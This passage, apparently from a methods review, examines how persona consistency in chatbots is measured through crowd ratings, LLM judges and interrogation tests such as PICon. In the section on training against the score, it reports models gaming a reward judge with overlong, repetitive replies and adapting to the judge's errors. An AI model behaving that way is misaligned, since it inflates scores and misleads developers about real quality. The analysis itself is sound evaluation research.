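To pass the check, workers had to reliably rate gibberish below conversation. In the first run, 173 of 249 workers passed (69.5%), compared with 139 of 248 (56.0%) in the second, which used the same set-up. The gap is about three standard errors, so the mix of people taking the task had probably changed. Without the check, between 30% and 44% of the workers in the results would have been people who failed it. Some of them may simply have disliked all six chatbots. Low pay probably contributed to the failures, since workers earned 99 cents for six conversations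 of nearly seven minutes each, or about $1.50 an hour.

Passing the check does not show that a worker can spot a contradiction. Anyone paying attention will notice that "I i am 4 felicia!" is nonsense, but the same person may miss that a fluent chatbot has given two different ages. A study of persona consistency would need a different control, for example a fluent chatbot whose answers about itself each come from a different person.

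### Strict and lenient workers

Ji and colleagues corrected for strict and lenient workers by standardising each worker's scores:

standardised score = (score − the worker's mean) / the worker's standard deviation

In an invented example, a strict worker's ratings have a mean of 30 and a standard deviation of 10, and a lenient worker's have a mean of 70 and a standard deviation of 20. The strict worker gives a chatbot 40, a standardised score of +1. The lenient worker gives the same chatbot 60, a standardised score of −0.5. Although the lenient worker's raw score is higher, only the strict worker rated the chatbot above their own average.

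Standardising removes the absolute level of the ratings, so a consistency score of 0.7 means that a chatbot scored above the typical rating, but not necessarily that it was any good. In the raw averages, the chatbot that workers found most consistent got 58 out of 100 in the first run and 59 in the second.

It can also remove real differences. Each worker talked to only five of the ten chatbots, and one who happened to get the best five would have a high mean because those chatbots were better. With random assignment and more than a hundred workers, such imbalances should roughly even out.

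### How well the second run matched the first

For each statement, Ji and colleagues calculated the correlation between the ten chatbots' average scores in the two runs.

| Rating | Correlation, standardised scores | Correlation, raw scores |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | 0.969 | 0.959 |
| Fluent | 0.960 | 0.951 |
| Interesting | 0.952 | 0.947 |
| Stays on topic | 0.951 | 0.951 |
| Repetitive | 0.936 | 0.945 |
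| Fun | 0.927 | 0.919 |
| Consistent | 0.899 | 0.880 |
| Robotic | 0.646 | 0.783 |

These figures are high for crowd workers who could talk about anything they liked. Standardisation raised them only slightly, and it made the match worse for "robotic".

The paper's text overstates the correlations in its table. According to the text, they are above 0.94 in almost all cases, with "robotic" as the exception at over 0.7. In the table, "repetitive", "fun" and "consistent" are also below 0.94, and "robotic" is at 0.646. The text does match another comparison in the paper, between the first run and a third run in which workers had a set topic, so the authors may have confused the two comparisons.

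Each correlation is also based on only ten chatbots. By the usual approximation, the 95% confidence interval for "consistent" runs from about 0.62 to 0.98, and the one for "robotic" from 0.03 to 0.91. Even the overall correlation could plausibly be as low as 0.87. The ten chatbots were five designs, each tested with and without a persona, so they were not unrelated systems.

The ten chatbots also differed widely in quality, which makes a high correlation easier to get. Two of the designs used the Transformer, the type of network behind current language models, and all four of their versions scored higher on consistency than the other six chatbots in both runs. Among those six, the correlation for "consistent" is only about 0.53. Some drop is inevitable when the range narrows, but developers usually want to compare systems of similar quality.

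Ji and colleagues also tested every pair of chatbots for a significant difference in overall score. At the usual 5% threshold, the conclusion was the same in both runs 82% of the time. A researcher comparing only two of these chatbots would have had nearly a one in five chance of reaching a different conclusion in the second run.

### Chatbots with personas were often rated less consistent

The versions with a persona had a profile of about five sentences, as in PersonaChat. One would expect this to make them more consistent, but the standardised scores for consistency mostly point the other way:

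| Design | Run 1, no persona | Run 1, persona | Run 2, no persona | Run 2, persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bi-encoder (Transformer) | 0.71 | 0.44 | 0.73 | 0.56 |
| Poly-encoder (Transformer) | 0.61 | 0.37 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| Memory network | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.23 | 0.03 |
| Sequence-to-sequence | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.39 | 0.03 |
| LSTM (an older kind of network) | −0.14 | −0.20 | −0.08 | 0.04 |

Workers judged the version without a persona more consistent in seven of the ten comparisons. In the original PersonaChat experiment, the gains from a profile were small, and none was statistically distinguishable from zero.

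The data suggest that many workers may have taken "consistent throughout the conversation" to mean that the chatbot stuck to the subject. Across the ten chatbots in the first run, scores for "consistent" and "stays on topic" had a correlation of 0.969, and personas lowered the topic scores sharply. The bi-encoder scored 0.96 for staying on topic without a persona and 0.40 with one. Workers chose the subject themselves, and a chatbot whose profile is about cats may keep coming back to cats. Another possible explanation is that a chatbot with a profile makes more specific claims and so has more to contradict, like the Speaker Model in 2016.

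If so, the experiment measured something repeatable other than persona consistency. A high correlation between runs can't rule this out, because workers in both runs read the same sentence and could misread it in the same way. A question about whether two particular answers can both be true is much harder to misread.

### Noisy ratings and stable averages

One worker's rating of one conversation is a poor guide to a chatbot's quality. Ji and colleagues argue that this matters little as long as the errors are random, because they cancel out in a large sample.

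Suppose one chatbot's true score is 55 out of 100 and another's is 45, and single ratings vary around those scores with a standard deviation of 30. With one rating each, the better chatbot scores higher only 59% of the time. With 100 ratings each, the standard error is 30 / √100 = 3 points for each average and √(3² + 3²) = 4.2 points for the difference between them. The better chatbot then scores higher 99% of the time, even though individual workers are no more reliable. After screening, Ji and colleagues had between 73 and 114 conversations per chatbot in each of the two runs.

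Averaging helps less when the question is about one conversation rather than a whole system, because few studies pay 100 people to read the same transcript. *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?* (Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues, 2026) kept ratings from 117 crowd workers, who together read 200 conversations about which film to watch and scored 18 qualities from 1 to 5. Each conversation had about five ratings. Both speakers in these conversations were people, though researchers use such transcripts to stand in for conversations with chatbots that recommend things.

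The study's main measure is the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the conversations:

ICC = V_c / (V_c + V_e)

V_c is the variance between conversations and V_e is the variance from everything else. If V_c is 0.3 and V_e is 0.7, the ICC is 0.3. An ICC of 0 means that two ratings of the same conversation are no more alike than ratings of two different ones.

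Müller and colleagues calculated this in two ways. The simpler model has no term for the worker, so it treats a strict worker's low scores as random error. It gave an ICC of 0.00 for 17 of the 18 qualities. Their other model estimates the variance between strict and lenient workers, V_w, separately:

reliability of one rating = V_c / (V_c + V_w + V_e)

This gave values from 0.12 for how human the recommender seemed to 0.30 for accuracy and satisfaction. They explain that workers broadly agreed on which conversations were better but used the scale differently. If one worker's scores run from 1 to 3 and another's from 3 to 5, they may give the conversation they both prefer a 3 and a 5. Without a term for the worker, the model treats that gap as noise.

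This explains only part of the result. V_w is in the denominator of the second formula too, so differences in strictness between workers lower both figures. With workers assigned at random, the two figures should be about the same, as they were for the one remaining quality, transparency (0.22 by both methods). A fall from 0.30 to 0.00 looks more like a fault in fitting the simpler model than a fact about the workers. Krippendorff's alpha, which doesn't depend on either model, was 0.28 for accuracy. A single rating therefore probably carried some information, but not much.

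If R is the reliability of one rating, the reliability of an average of k ratings is

R_k = kR / (1 + (k − 1)R)

With R = 0.30 and about five workers, this gives 0.69. Reaching 0.90 would take 21 workers per conversation for accuracy and 66 for humanness.

The low figure for humanness may be due to the transcripts rather than the workers. Every recommender in them was human, so there was probably little real difference to detect, and reliability must be low when V_c is small. Ratings of persona consistency will have the same problem if nearly all the chatbots under test are consistent, just as kappa does when contradictions are rare.

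The workers' scores for satisfaction, trust and willingness to use the system also tended to rise and fall together, as did their scores for accuracy, usefulness and clarity. Psychologists call this a halo effect, in which a good general impression raises every score. It could also have contributed to the close match between the scores for "consistent" and "stays on topic" in 2022.

### When agreement is misleading

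Agreement between workers can depend heavily on how a question is asked. In preliminary trials for *Towards an Automatic Turing Test*, Lowe, Noseworthy and colleagues (2017) had 18 workers rate the same 40 replies. Kappa was 0.12 when they asked how specific a reply was, but 0.31 when they asked how common it was and gave clearer examples.

They also asked the workers whether the conversation before the reply made sense, yes or no. Agreement was above 0.9 in 45 cases and below 0.1 in 113. The paper calls these cases "participants", which can't be right because there were only 18 workers. The cases are presumably pairs of workers, although 18 people make only 153 pairs and the two counts add up to 158.

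A split this sharp could occur even if the workers did not form two distinct groups. There were only ten conversations, and a worker who answered "yes" to all ten would have a kappa of 0 with anyone who answered "no" even once.

For their main study, Lowe and colleagues removed workers whose agreement with others was below 0.2, and the rest had a median kappa of 0.63. Removing people who disagree raises agreement whether or not they were wrong. Ji and colleagues avoided this problem by using a broken chatbot to screen workers.

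Workers may also agree because the study nudged them all the same way. Santhanam, Karduni and Shaikh (2020), in *Studying the Effects of Cognitive Biases in Evaluation of Conversational Agents*, tested for anchoring, people's tendency to stay close to the first number they see. They asked 77 workers to score chatbot replies with any number they liked. About half also saw a reference reply with a score of 100.

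The reference raised the average rating from 59 to 73 when workers scored two qualities on one screen, and from 61 to 69 when each quality had its own screen. It also changed the intraclass correlation:

| Quality and layout | No reference | Reference scored 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Readability, both qualities on one screen | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| Readability, separate screens | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| Coherence, both qualities on one screen | 0.76 | 0.86 |
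| Coherence, separate screens | 0.15 | 0.73 |

"Coherence" here meant that a reply suited the conversation, not that a speaker's statements agreed with each other. If a paper reported only agreement, the rise from 0.15 to 0.73 would look like a great success. But a reference may help workers understand the question, or it may just give them a number to stay near, and this experiment doesn't show which. Workers saw both the reference's number and its text, so the experiment also doesn't show which of those had the effect.

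The broken chatbot of 2022 could also have acted as an anchor, since a worker who met it first might have rated the next five more generously. Because the order was random, this would have added noise to the comparison without favouring any one chatbot.

### Language models in the crowd

All of this assumes that the judges are people and that their opinions are their own, which is no longer safe.

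For *Real-World Summarization*, Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood (2025) paid 124 workers to mark errors in short hotel advertisements by comparing them with longer descriptions. Two of each worker's ten examples were attention checks. One check was an advertisement that promised views across the Hudson River from a hotel in Dubai. Only 24% of the workers passed the checks, despite three pilot studies and a bonus for passing. Two language models, Gemma3 and o3-mini, passed the Dubai check.

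The models were not good judges overall. o3-mini missed most of the errors that people marked, and neither model agreed with the human workers as closely as two groups of workers agreed with each other. The workers were also unreliable. When the company's experts checked a sample of the passages workers had marked, they found nothing wrong with slightly over half. The task involved searching long texts, so workers would probably do better at comparing two short answers about a home town. But passing an attention check no longer shows that a person was paying attention if a language model can pass it too.

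How often workers hand their tasks to a model depends heavily on where researchers recruit them. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran the same five-minute survey on two platforms in the summer of 2025. They recorded copying and pasting and asked people at the end whether they had used AI. From this evidence, they suspected 8% of respondents on Prolific of using a language model for written answers, compared with 83.7% on Mechanical Turk, the platform that Ji and colleagues had used. These cases were not confirmed, and each group had only about 50 people, but the difference is far too large to be chance.

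Simple countermeasures had mixed results. When Xu and Malkin asked another 50 people on Prolific not to use AI, they detected no AI use. When they disabled copying and pasting on Mechanical Turk, 29% of respondents gave useless answers such as "yes" to open questions. Asking for the shape of a red ball worked fairly well as a way to detect AI use. Most suspected AI users wrote something like "sphere", while most other people wrote "round" or "circle".

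Researchers have noticed the problem but may be looking for the wrong signs. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers, 100 of whom had collected written answers from crowds. Of those 100, 44 had seen answers they thought a language model had written, and 28 of the 44 named unusually fast completion as a clue. In Xu and Malkin's data, people suspected of using a language model were if anything slower, with a median of about ten minutes compared with six for everyone else.

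Both studies concern written answers. A worker who only ticks "consistent" or "contradictory" has less reason to consult a model and leaves fewer traces of doing so. Xu and Malkin collected their data before AI agents that operate a web browser were widely available. Such an agent could also tick the answers. In a repeat of the 2022 experiment, it could hold all six conversations and would easily notice which chatbot talked gibberish.

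Workers can also defer to a model while doing the task themselves. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) describes an experiment with 410 workers, in which groups of five labelled the themes in quotations from community discussions about vaccination. Without seeing GPT-4's suggestions, a majority of the five chose 40% of the labels that GPT-4 had chosen. When workers could see the suggestions, the majority chose 81% to 87% of them. The suggestions didn't save the workers any time. Workers failed the test questions about as often with the suggestions as without them, so those questions would not have revealed the change.

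Schroeder and colleagues then graded GPT-4 against the workers' labels, as a researcher might to see whether a model can replace people. Its F1 score was 0.47 against the labels of people who had worked alone and 0.79 against those of people who had seen its suggestions. The themes they labelled were open to interpretation, and workers might defer less to a model on a factual question such as whether Chicago is in England. They might well defer on whether User 2's business major is consistent with studying psychology.

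A model also does not necessarily stand out from the other judges. In *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?*, He, Leng and colleagues (2025) replaced one human judge at a time with a language model and checked whether agreement within the group changed. They found no meaningful difference for film ratings, but could not show that the model was equivalent to a person in judging the truthfulness of political statements.

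Averaging does not cancel out errors that come from a shared model. Suppose a third of the judges copy their ratings from the same model, and it scores a chatbot 15 points too high. The average is then 5 points too high, whether there are 30 judges or 3,000. A second run with the same proportion of copied ratings would repeat the error, and the correlation between the two runs could still be high.

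## Replacing the human judge with a language model: a 2025 study of simulated people

Some researchers openly use a language model as the judge instead of a crowd of people. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, did this for conversations in which language models played a patient talking to a therapist, a student talking to a teacher, or a stranger making conversation. Developers use such simulated people to train and test other AI systems, and a counselling program will learn little from a patient who is depressed in one message and cheerful in the next.

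Each simulated person had a written profile, which gave chat partners a life story, students one of 27 learning styles, and patients a condition such as social anxiety. Three small open models, versions of Llama, Gemma and Mistral, played these people in conversations of 10 to 60 lines. A larger Llama model, with 70 billion parameters, was the judge.

### Three ways to score a conversation

For every comparison, the judge gives a verdict J, which is 1 for consistent and 0 for inconsistent. Prompt-to-line consistency compares each of the speaker's T lines, r₁ to r_T, with the profile P:

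prompt-to-line = (1 / T) Σ J(P, r_t)

One conversation used a profile of Ethan, who grew up in Wisconsin and works on sustainability at a brewery. The model playing him wrote one line in which he came from the Pacific Northwest and worked in search and rescue, and another describing a rescue on a cliff. The judge marked both lines as contradictions and passed the other three, for a score of 3/5 = 0.6. One of the lines it passed also referred to the false job, describing how Ethan had joined the non-profit he worked for. The judge received each line without the rest of the conversation, so it could not tell which non-profit he meant.

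Line-to-line consistency compares each line with the same speaker's earlier lines:

line-to-line = (1 / (T − 1)) Σ min J(r_i, r_t), for t from 2 to T and all i < t

Because of the minimum, a line fails if it conflicts with even one earlier line. Suppose a student speaks five lines, saying in the first that she learns best from lectures and in the fourth that she can't follow them. The first line isn't scored because no line comes before it. Of the other four, only the fourth fails, so the score is 3/4 = 0.75. The judge read the conversation so far, but not the profile, and listed any earlier lines that conflicted with the new one.

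This score depends heavily on the order of the lines. If a speaker names Chicago as home in the first of ten lines and England in the other nine, every later line conflicts with the first and the score is 0. If the same ten lines are reordered so that Chicago comes last, the score is 8/9, or 0.89.

For Q&A consistency, the judge writes K multiple-choice questions about the profile, each with a correct answer a_k. The model playing the person answers all of them after every line, and the judge marks whether each answer, â_{t,k}, matches:

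Q&A = (1 / TK) Σ J(a_k, â_{t,k}), for all T lines and K questions

Abdulhai and colleagues give the example of a patient whose profile says she avoids crowds. If the model playing her starts praising large gatherings, it may also pick the wrong answer to a question about how comfortable she is in company. Five questions for each of ten lines produce 50 answers, and eight wrong ones would give a score of 0.84. The model has the profile in its prompt while it answers, so wrong answers suggest that the conversation has led the model to contradict facts it could have looked up.

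Line-to-line consistency is the closest of these to a question pair, because it measures coherence without needing a profile. But nobody plans the questions, so a contradiction can appear only if the speaker returns to an earlier subject. The Q&A measure uses planned questions, but it checks the answers against the profile, not against each other.

### A false life that hangs together

| Role | Model | Prompt-to-line | Line-to-line | Q&A |
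|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student | Llama 8B | 0.824 | 0.800 | 0.867 |
| Student | Gemma 2B | 0.511 | 0.928 | 0.870 |
| Student | Mistral 7B | 0.728 | 0.975 | 0.892 |
| Patient | Llama 8B | 0.657 | 0.681 | 0.779 |
| Patient | Gemma 2B | 0.665 | 0.984 | 0.854 |
| Patient | Mistral 7B | 0.863 | 0.964 | 0.810 |
| Chat partner | Llama 8B | 0.619 | 0.992 | 0.752 |
| Chat partner | Gemma 2B | 0.871 | 0.900 | 0.780 |
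| Chat partner | Mistral 7B | 0.955 | 0.984 | 0.793 |

Llama's scores as a chat partner show how much coherence and fidelity can differ. Its lines almost never conflicted with each other, but more than a third conflicted with the profile. The false Ethan is an example, since his invented career stays much the same from line to line. For Llama and Mistral, line-to-line scores rose in longer conversations while prompt-to-line scores fell. Abdulhai and colleagues suspect that lines which depart from the profile tend to agree with each other, and they call the line-to-line measure less reliable for that reason. That is a good reason not to use it to measure fidelity, but it measured coherence correctly.

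Larger models were also inconsistent when playing patients. In a sample of 30 conversations, the prompt-to-line score was 0.639 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama and 0.459 for Qwen3 32B, though both scored above 0.97 as chat partners.

Some of these low scores may reflect errors by the judge. The paper prints nine conversations with the judge's explanations, and several verdicts look wrong. One patient, Alex, has impostor syndrome and credits every success to luck. When the model playing Alex spoke of living on borrowed time, one wrong move away from collapse, the judge marked the line as inconsistent, although that fear is typical of the condition. Alex's score of 0.4 comes from three doubtful verdicts like this one.

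The judge had to answer YES if a line contradicted the profile and NO if it fitted. In six of the 15 printed verdicts on student conversations, the answer conflicts with the judge's own explanation. One student scored 0.4 because the judge answered YES to three lines after writing that they suited the profile. Answers that matched the explanations would have given a score of 1.0. These examples are not a random sample, and people agreed with the judge on 90% of student lines for this measure, so such errors may be less common overall.

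### Thirty people and one model

To check the judge, Abdulhai and colleagues recruited thirty annotators and asked 75 questions. Each question showed a profile, the conversation so far and one line, which the annotator rated from 1 (completely inconsistent) to 6 (completely consistent). The study then counted ratings of 4 or more as consistent and the rest as inconsistent. Under this split, ratings of 3 and 4 count as a disagreement even though they are closer together than ratings of 4 and 6, which count as an agreement.

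The paper reports the results twice, with different figures:

| Comparison | Where | Raw agreement | Fleiss's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with each other | Tables | 72.91% | 0.303 |
| People with the model | Tables | 80.03% | 0.552 |
| People with each other | Prose | 69.16% | 0.063 |
| People with the model | Prose | 76.73% | 0.400 |

The model comes out ahead in both versions, but the versions differ on whether the people agreed at all. One reports a kappa of 0.303, which is modest, and the other reports 0.063, which is close to chance.

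The detailed results also include an impossible pair of numbers. For the diagnostic questions in casual chat, raw agreement between the model and people is 49.60% and kappa is 0.504. Kappa can't exceed raw agreement on the same labels, so the two figures must come from different calculations. For Fleiss's kappa with two labels the limit is stricter still, because chance agreement is then at least 50%:

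κ ≤ (p_o − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 2p_o − 1

With p_o = 0.496, kappa could be at most −0.008, slightly worse than chance. Two of the other eight rows exceed this limit by a little. If the raw figure is the correct one, the judge matched people on these questions no better than a coin toss would.

### Agreeing with the majority

Abdulhai and colleagues conclude that the language model judge is substantially more reliable than human raters. The figures don't support this, because a judge that always gives the majority's answer can agree with the raters more than they agree with each other.

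Suppose each line has a label that most people would choose, and each person independently chooses it 84% of the time. Two people then agree on 0.84² + 0.16² = 73% of lines, while a model that always gives the majority label agrees with each person on 84%. This is roughly the pattern in the paper's tables. The calculation holds whether or not the majority is right.

Now suppose the majority is wrong about one line in five, perhaps because those contradictions take some thought. The model still agrees with each person 84% of the time, but a fifth of its verdicts are wrong. A judge who made no mistakes would agree with each person on only 0.8 × 0.84 + 0.2 × 0.16 = 70% of lines, and so would look slightly worse than an ordinary annotator.

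Real data show the same effect. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared models with three human coders per text. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was on average 0.08 higher when models were compared with the coders' majority label than with each coder separately. According to the paper, higher agreement does not necessarily mean more accurate labels, because a majority can outvote a defensible reading.

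*Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026) also found that people agreed with model judges more often than with each other. People and two models judged which of two systems a user would find more satisfying. People agreed with the models 59.0% of the time (kappa 0.337) and with each other 47.4% of the time (kappa 0.189). Part of the disagreement came from ties, which people called in 22% of ratings and the two models in 0.6% and 7.4%. Without ties, people agreed with the models 76.3% of the time and with each other 65.1% of the time.

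It is fairer to test whether a model could take one person's place. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) leaves out one annotator at a time and checks whether the model matches the others about as well as that person did. In *AltRA-Test*, Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) adapted the idea for data in which different people label different items. They drew three human labels for each item, replaced one with the model's, and checked whether disagreement grew by more than 10%. Models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and data set (35.3%) with a standard prompt, and in 95 (47.3%) with the best prompt for each.

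Passing such a test can be good evidence of accuracy. One data set consisted of pictures with known correct labels, and people labeled them correctly 94% of the time. Nine combinations of model and prompt were at least as accurate as people, and eight of them passed. None of the 36 less accurate combinations did. But comparing a model with people cannot reveal an error they share.

Omar and colleagues advise using their test only where human agreement is at least 0.2. In their simulations, a model that answered at random could pass once agreement fell below 0.1. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is close enough to Fleiss's kappa for a rough comparison. In Abdulhai and colleagues' tables, the kappas for human agreement on the three roles run from 0.213 to 0.259, just above the recommended minimum, but the 0.063 in their prose is low enough for random answers to pass.

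### Which people, and which question

A measurement is reliable if repeating it gives similar results, and valid if it measures what it is supposed to. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers have mostly justified model judges by showing that the models' scores correlate with human scores, which is weak support if the human scores are doubtful.

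Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, gives an example in which three experts and five crowd workers rated the same 1,600 summaries of news articles. One model judge's scores had an average correlation of 0.55 with the experts' ratings and 0.04 with the crowd's. Each crowd worker's ratings correlated at more than 0.6 with the average of the others, so the workers were not clicking at random. The experts' ratings predicted the crowd's no better than the model's scores did. The two groups had apparently measured different things, each fairly reliably.

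Similarly, if crowd workers take "consistent" to mean "stays on topic", as the 2022 ratings suggest, a model could closely match their consistency ratings and still miss contradictions.

Model judges do better when they have something definite to check. In *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026), three people followed the same procedure as a model judge on 100 paired examples. The judge's scores had a correlation with theirs of 0.87 to 0.91 for whether a reply fitted the assigned persona, but 0.36 to 0.69 for whether the style stayed the same across turns. The people also agreed weakly with each other about style.

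Personality is harder to judge than facts. *Do LLMs Understand Personality?* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test in which judges score how well a reply suits a profile such as "highly agreeable". Each group of replies contains one true match and two near misses. For example, a warm thank-you to a friend suits the agreeable speaker, while an equally friendly reply that proposes dinner and drinks came from an extravert's profile.

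The study also proposes a method called PRISM, in which a language model separately assesses three aspects of a reply: what it tries to do, how it treats the other person, and its wording. PRISM takes the probability the model assigns to the label "aligned" for each aspect and averages the three.

| Judge | True match scored highest | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, scoring directly | 3.9% | 58.3% |
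| GPT-5.4, scoring directly after considering the three aspects | 46.6% | 79.1% |
| Qwen with PRISM | 68.2% | 80.9% |
| People | 75.0% | 90.5% |

The first column exaggerates the differences because it counts a tie for first place as a failure. Direct judges often produced ties because they gave whole-number scores from 1 to 5. This is how Llama could score 3.9% when random guessing without ties would score 33%. The second column gives half a point for a tie, which shrinks PRISM's lead over GPT-5.4 from 21.6 points to 1.8. People are still about ten points ahead of both, though their figures come from only 50 groups. Direct judges also tended to give high scores to plausible replies that were out of character, and their results changed when the scale had seven points instead of five.

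None of this shows that a current model would miss a plain contradiction between two ages. *PersonaEval* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) doesn't show that either. In that study, models read two turns of dialogue and picked the second speaker from a short list of characters. The best model was right 68.8% of the time, and people were right 90.8% of the time. The models date from mid-2025, and the researchers had kept only items on which another model, Qwen-max, gave the correct answer no more than 50% confidence. Other models are therefore likely to do worse on these items than on ordinary dialogue.

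Several model judges provide less evidence than the same number of independent judges, because they tend to make the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured this overlap by having models choose the better of two answers. The design effect used for grouped question pairs in the 2016 experiment applies here too, with ρ as the average correlation between the judges' errors. Ten judges based on open models had a ρ of 0.206, so they counted as 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.206) = 3.5 judges with unrelated errors. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each 91% to 93% accurate, but their ρ was 0.56, so the three counted as 1.4 judges. A unanimous verdict from three leading models is therefore not much stronger evidence than a verdict from one.

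### Training against the score

Abdulhai and colleagues also used the judge to make the simulated people more consistent. They first trained the small Llama to imitate the conversations they had collected, then trained it further with reinforcement learning. In this second stage, the model writes new lines, the judge scores them for prompt-to-line consistency, and training makes high-scoring lines more likely.

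| Role | Original model | Imitation only | With reinforcement learning | Gain over the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat partner | 0.619 | 0.980 | 0.981 | 58.5% |
| Student | 0.824 | 0.826 | 0.994 | 20.6% |
| Patient | 0.657 | 0.561 | 0.904 | 37.6% |

The percentages are relative to the original score. The share of inconsistent lines fell even more steeply, from 38.1% to 1.9% for chat partners and from 34.3% to 9.6% for patients. For chat partners, though, nearly all of the gain came from imitation. Reinforcement learning made a clear difference only for students and patients.

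The same judge supplied the reward and measured the improvement, so the gains may look too large, as they did when the DECODE detector helped to choose BlenderBot's replies. Reinforcement learning increases this risk because the model can adapt to the judge's mistakes as well as its correct verdicts. For example, if the judge outputs YES for some lines that fit the profile, training will teach the model to avoid those lines too.

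*Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026) documents this kind of adaptation. Models trained to score well with a small Qwen judge began writing overlong replies, repeating recent turns word for word and needlessly reaffirming details of the conversation. When the researchers added a reward based on length, the models learned other tricks. The tricks worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, a stronger judge that was not used in training.

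The same tricks can work on prompt-to-line consistency, since a line passes if it doesn't contradict the profile, however little information it contains. In one of the printed conversations from before training, a model plays Anaís, a social work student from Chicago who likes to cook. The judge gave a perfect score to five lines in which Anaís repeatedly says that food connects people and cultures, and twice thanks the other speaker for taking an interest in her story.

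Abdulhai and colleagues also tested for side effects. On a general test of following instructions, the trained model did about as well as the original, winning 22.5% of comparisons against 22.9%. A different judge, GPT-4o-mini, rated the trained models' conversations on other qualities. The chat partners scored 96% for coherence, while the patients scored 50% for coherence, 40% for adaptivity and 35% for informativeness. Without matching scores for the untrained models, we can't tell whether training caused these weaknesses. The researchers state that human ratings support the gains in consistency, but they don't report those ratings separately. The same trained model later did poorly on *PICon*'s chained questions.

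Even a judge that applied the profile perfectly would reward the wrong behaviour in some conversations. Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge that real people change their minds, and that their method treats identity as fixed and may penalise reasonable changes. For example, a patient who arrives convinced that talking about feelings is a waste of time might think differently after 60 lines with a good therapist. A judge that compares each line with the original profile would mark that change as an error, just as it would if the patient recovered after one kind remark.

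## The 2026 interrogation test: chained questions, outside facts and repeats

A tester can question a chatbot about something it has already said or something in its profile, instead of waiting for it to return to an earlier subject.

### Questions about facts already stated

Lotfi, De Bruyn and colleagues (2022), in *What Was Your Name Again?*, tested chatbots' consistency with ConsisTest, a set of questions based on PersonaChat's profiles and conversations. In their opening example, a chatbot's profile names it Paul. The user gives their own name as Luna and later asks for the chatbot's name again, and the chatbot replies "my name is luna."

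ConsisTest has 3,125 questions, 1,100 about a fact in the profile and 2,025 about something the speaker said in the conversation. The researchers used software to generate most of the questions or extract them from the conversations, then cleaned up the results by hand. They placed each question either straight after the relevant fact or two turns later. Many profiles share the same sentences, so this produced 18,633 test cases.

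The scoring combines simple rules with natural language inference, because an inference program alone makes mistakes. One such program classified "My cats are called snow and winter" as entailing "They are called winter", although the second sentence names only one of the two cats. For open questions, ConsisTest therefore uses the inference program only to reject contradictions, and then scores the share of the correct keywords in the reply. Naming one cat out of two scores 0.5. For yes-or-no questions, it first checks how the reply begins, because a wrong answer can be followed by a statement that fits the profile. One chatbot with a BMW, asked whether it drove a Mercedes, replied "I do. I drive a bmw."

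Lotfi and colleagues compared these scores with human scores for 1,000 replies. The mean squared error was 0.047, against 0.220 for the same inference program without the rules. Two people scored 500 of the replies and agreed with a kappa of 0.94 on yes-or-no questions and 0.88 on open ones. Both kappas are far higher than the 0.41 for self-contradiction in the ABC-Eval data, probably because each question had a short, known answer.

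The test counts a reply of "I don't know" as inconsistent, which is fair here because the chatbot always had the answer in the text it was given.

The chatbot in the main experiment was a version of BART, a small language model with 140 million parameters. It scored 0.74 overall, but 81% of the test cases were about the profile. On those it scored 0.86 for open questions and 0.80 for yes-or-no questions. On facts from the conversation it scored only 0.35 and 0.57. To find out why, Lotfi and colleagues moved the facts from the conversation to other places in the text:

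| Position of the fact | Open questions | Yes-or-no questions |
|---|---|---|
| In the conversation | 0.35 | 0.57 |
| At the end of the profile | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| At the start of the profile | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Alone, with no other text | 0.90 | 0.82 |

The chatbot therefore had trouble mainly with using a fact from the middle of a chat, since the questions about the conversation were not much harder in themselves.

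It also got more profile questions wrong when the right answer was "no" (35%) than when it was "yes" (12%). In 87% of all these errors, the short answer at the start was wrong. For example, a chatbot asked whether it worked at a bar replied "yes I work at a school".

BART is long obsolete, but the test would be limited even with a newer model. People wrote the PersonaChat conversations, so the chatbot had to stand by statements it had not made. It also never had to invent anything, which is when a chatbot without a firm persona is most likely to contradict itself.

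### Ten questions, forty follow-ups and ten repeats

*PICon*, from a team at the South Korean university KAIST, forces chatbots to invent details. Its method borrows the logic, but not the coercion, of Hungarian secret police interrogations described in a declassified 1954 CIA report. The report lists three ways to expose a false identity: connected follow-up questions, confrontation with outside facts, and repetition.

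A session begins with ten questions from the World Values Survey, an international study of people's beliefs and circumstances, on topics such as year of birth, children, education, work and religion. GPT-5 then asks forty more questions, basing each one on the answers so far. It is instructed to assume that the speaker is faking an identity, and to get a name, such as an employer's, before pressing for the job title, the manager's name, the floor, the view from the window and the commute. After five or more questions, or two replies of "I don't know", it moves to another part of the speaker's life. Later it asks about earlier claims again in different words.

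Meanwhile, GPT-5.1 picks out places, institutions and other names that a web search could check. In the team's example, a persona claims to be a full-time professor who taught CS 161 at the University of California, Berkeley. GPT-5 looks up the course and asks whether the persona means the one on computer security. The persona says yes, but when GPT-5 asks about the professorship, the persona describes it as part-time.

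After the fiftieth answer, the program repeats the ten opening questions. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then scores the whole session. For the first fifty replies it calculates

cooperativeness = replies with real content / T

non-contradiction = 1 − contradictory replies / (T − t*)

internal consistency = 2 × cooperativeness × non-contradiction / (cooperativeness + non-contradiction)

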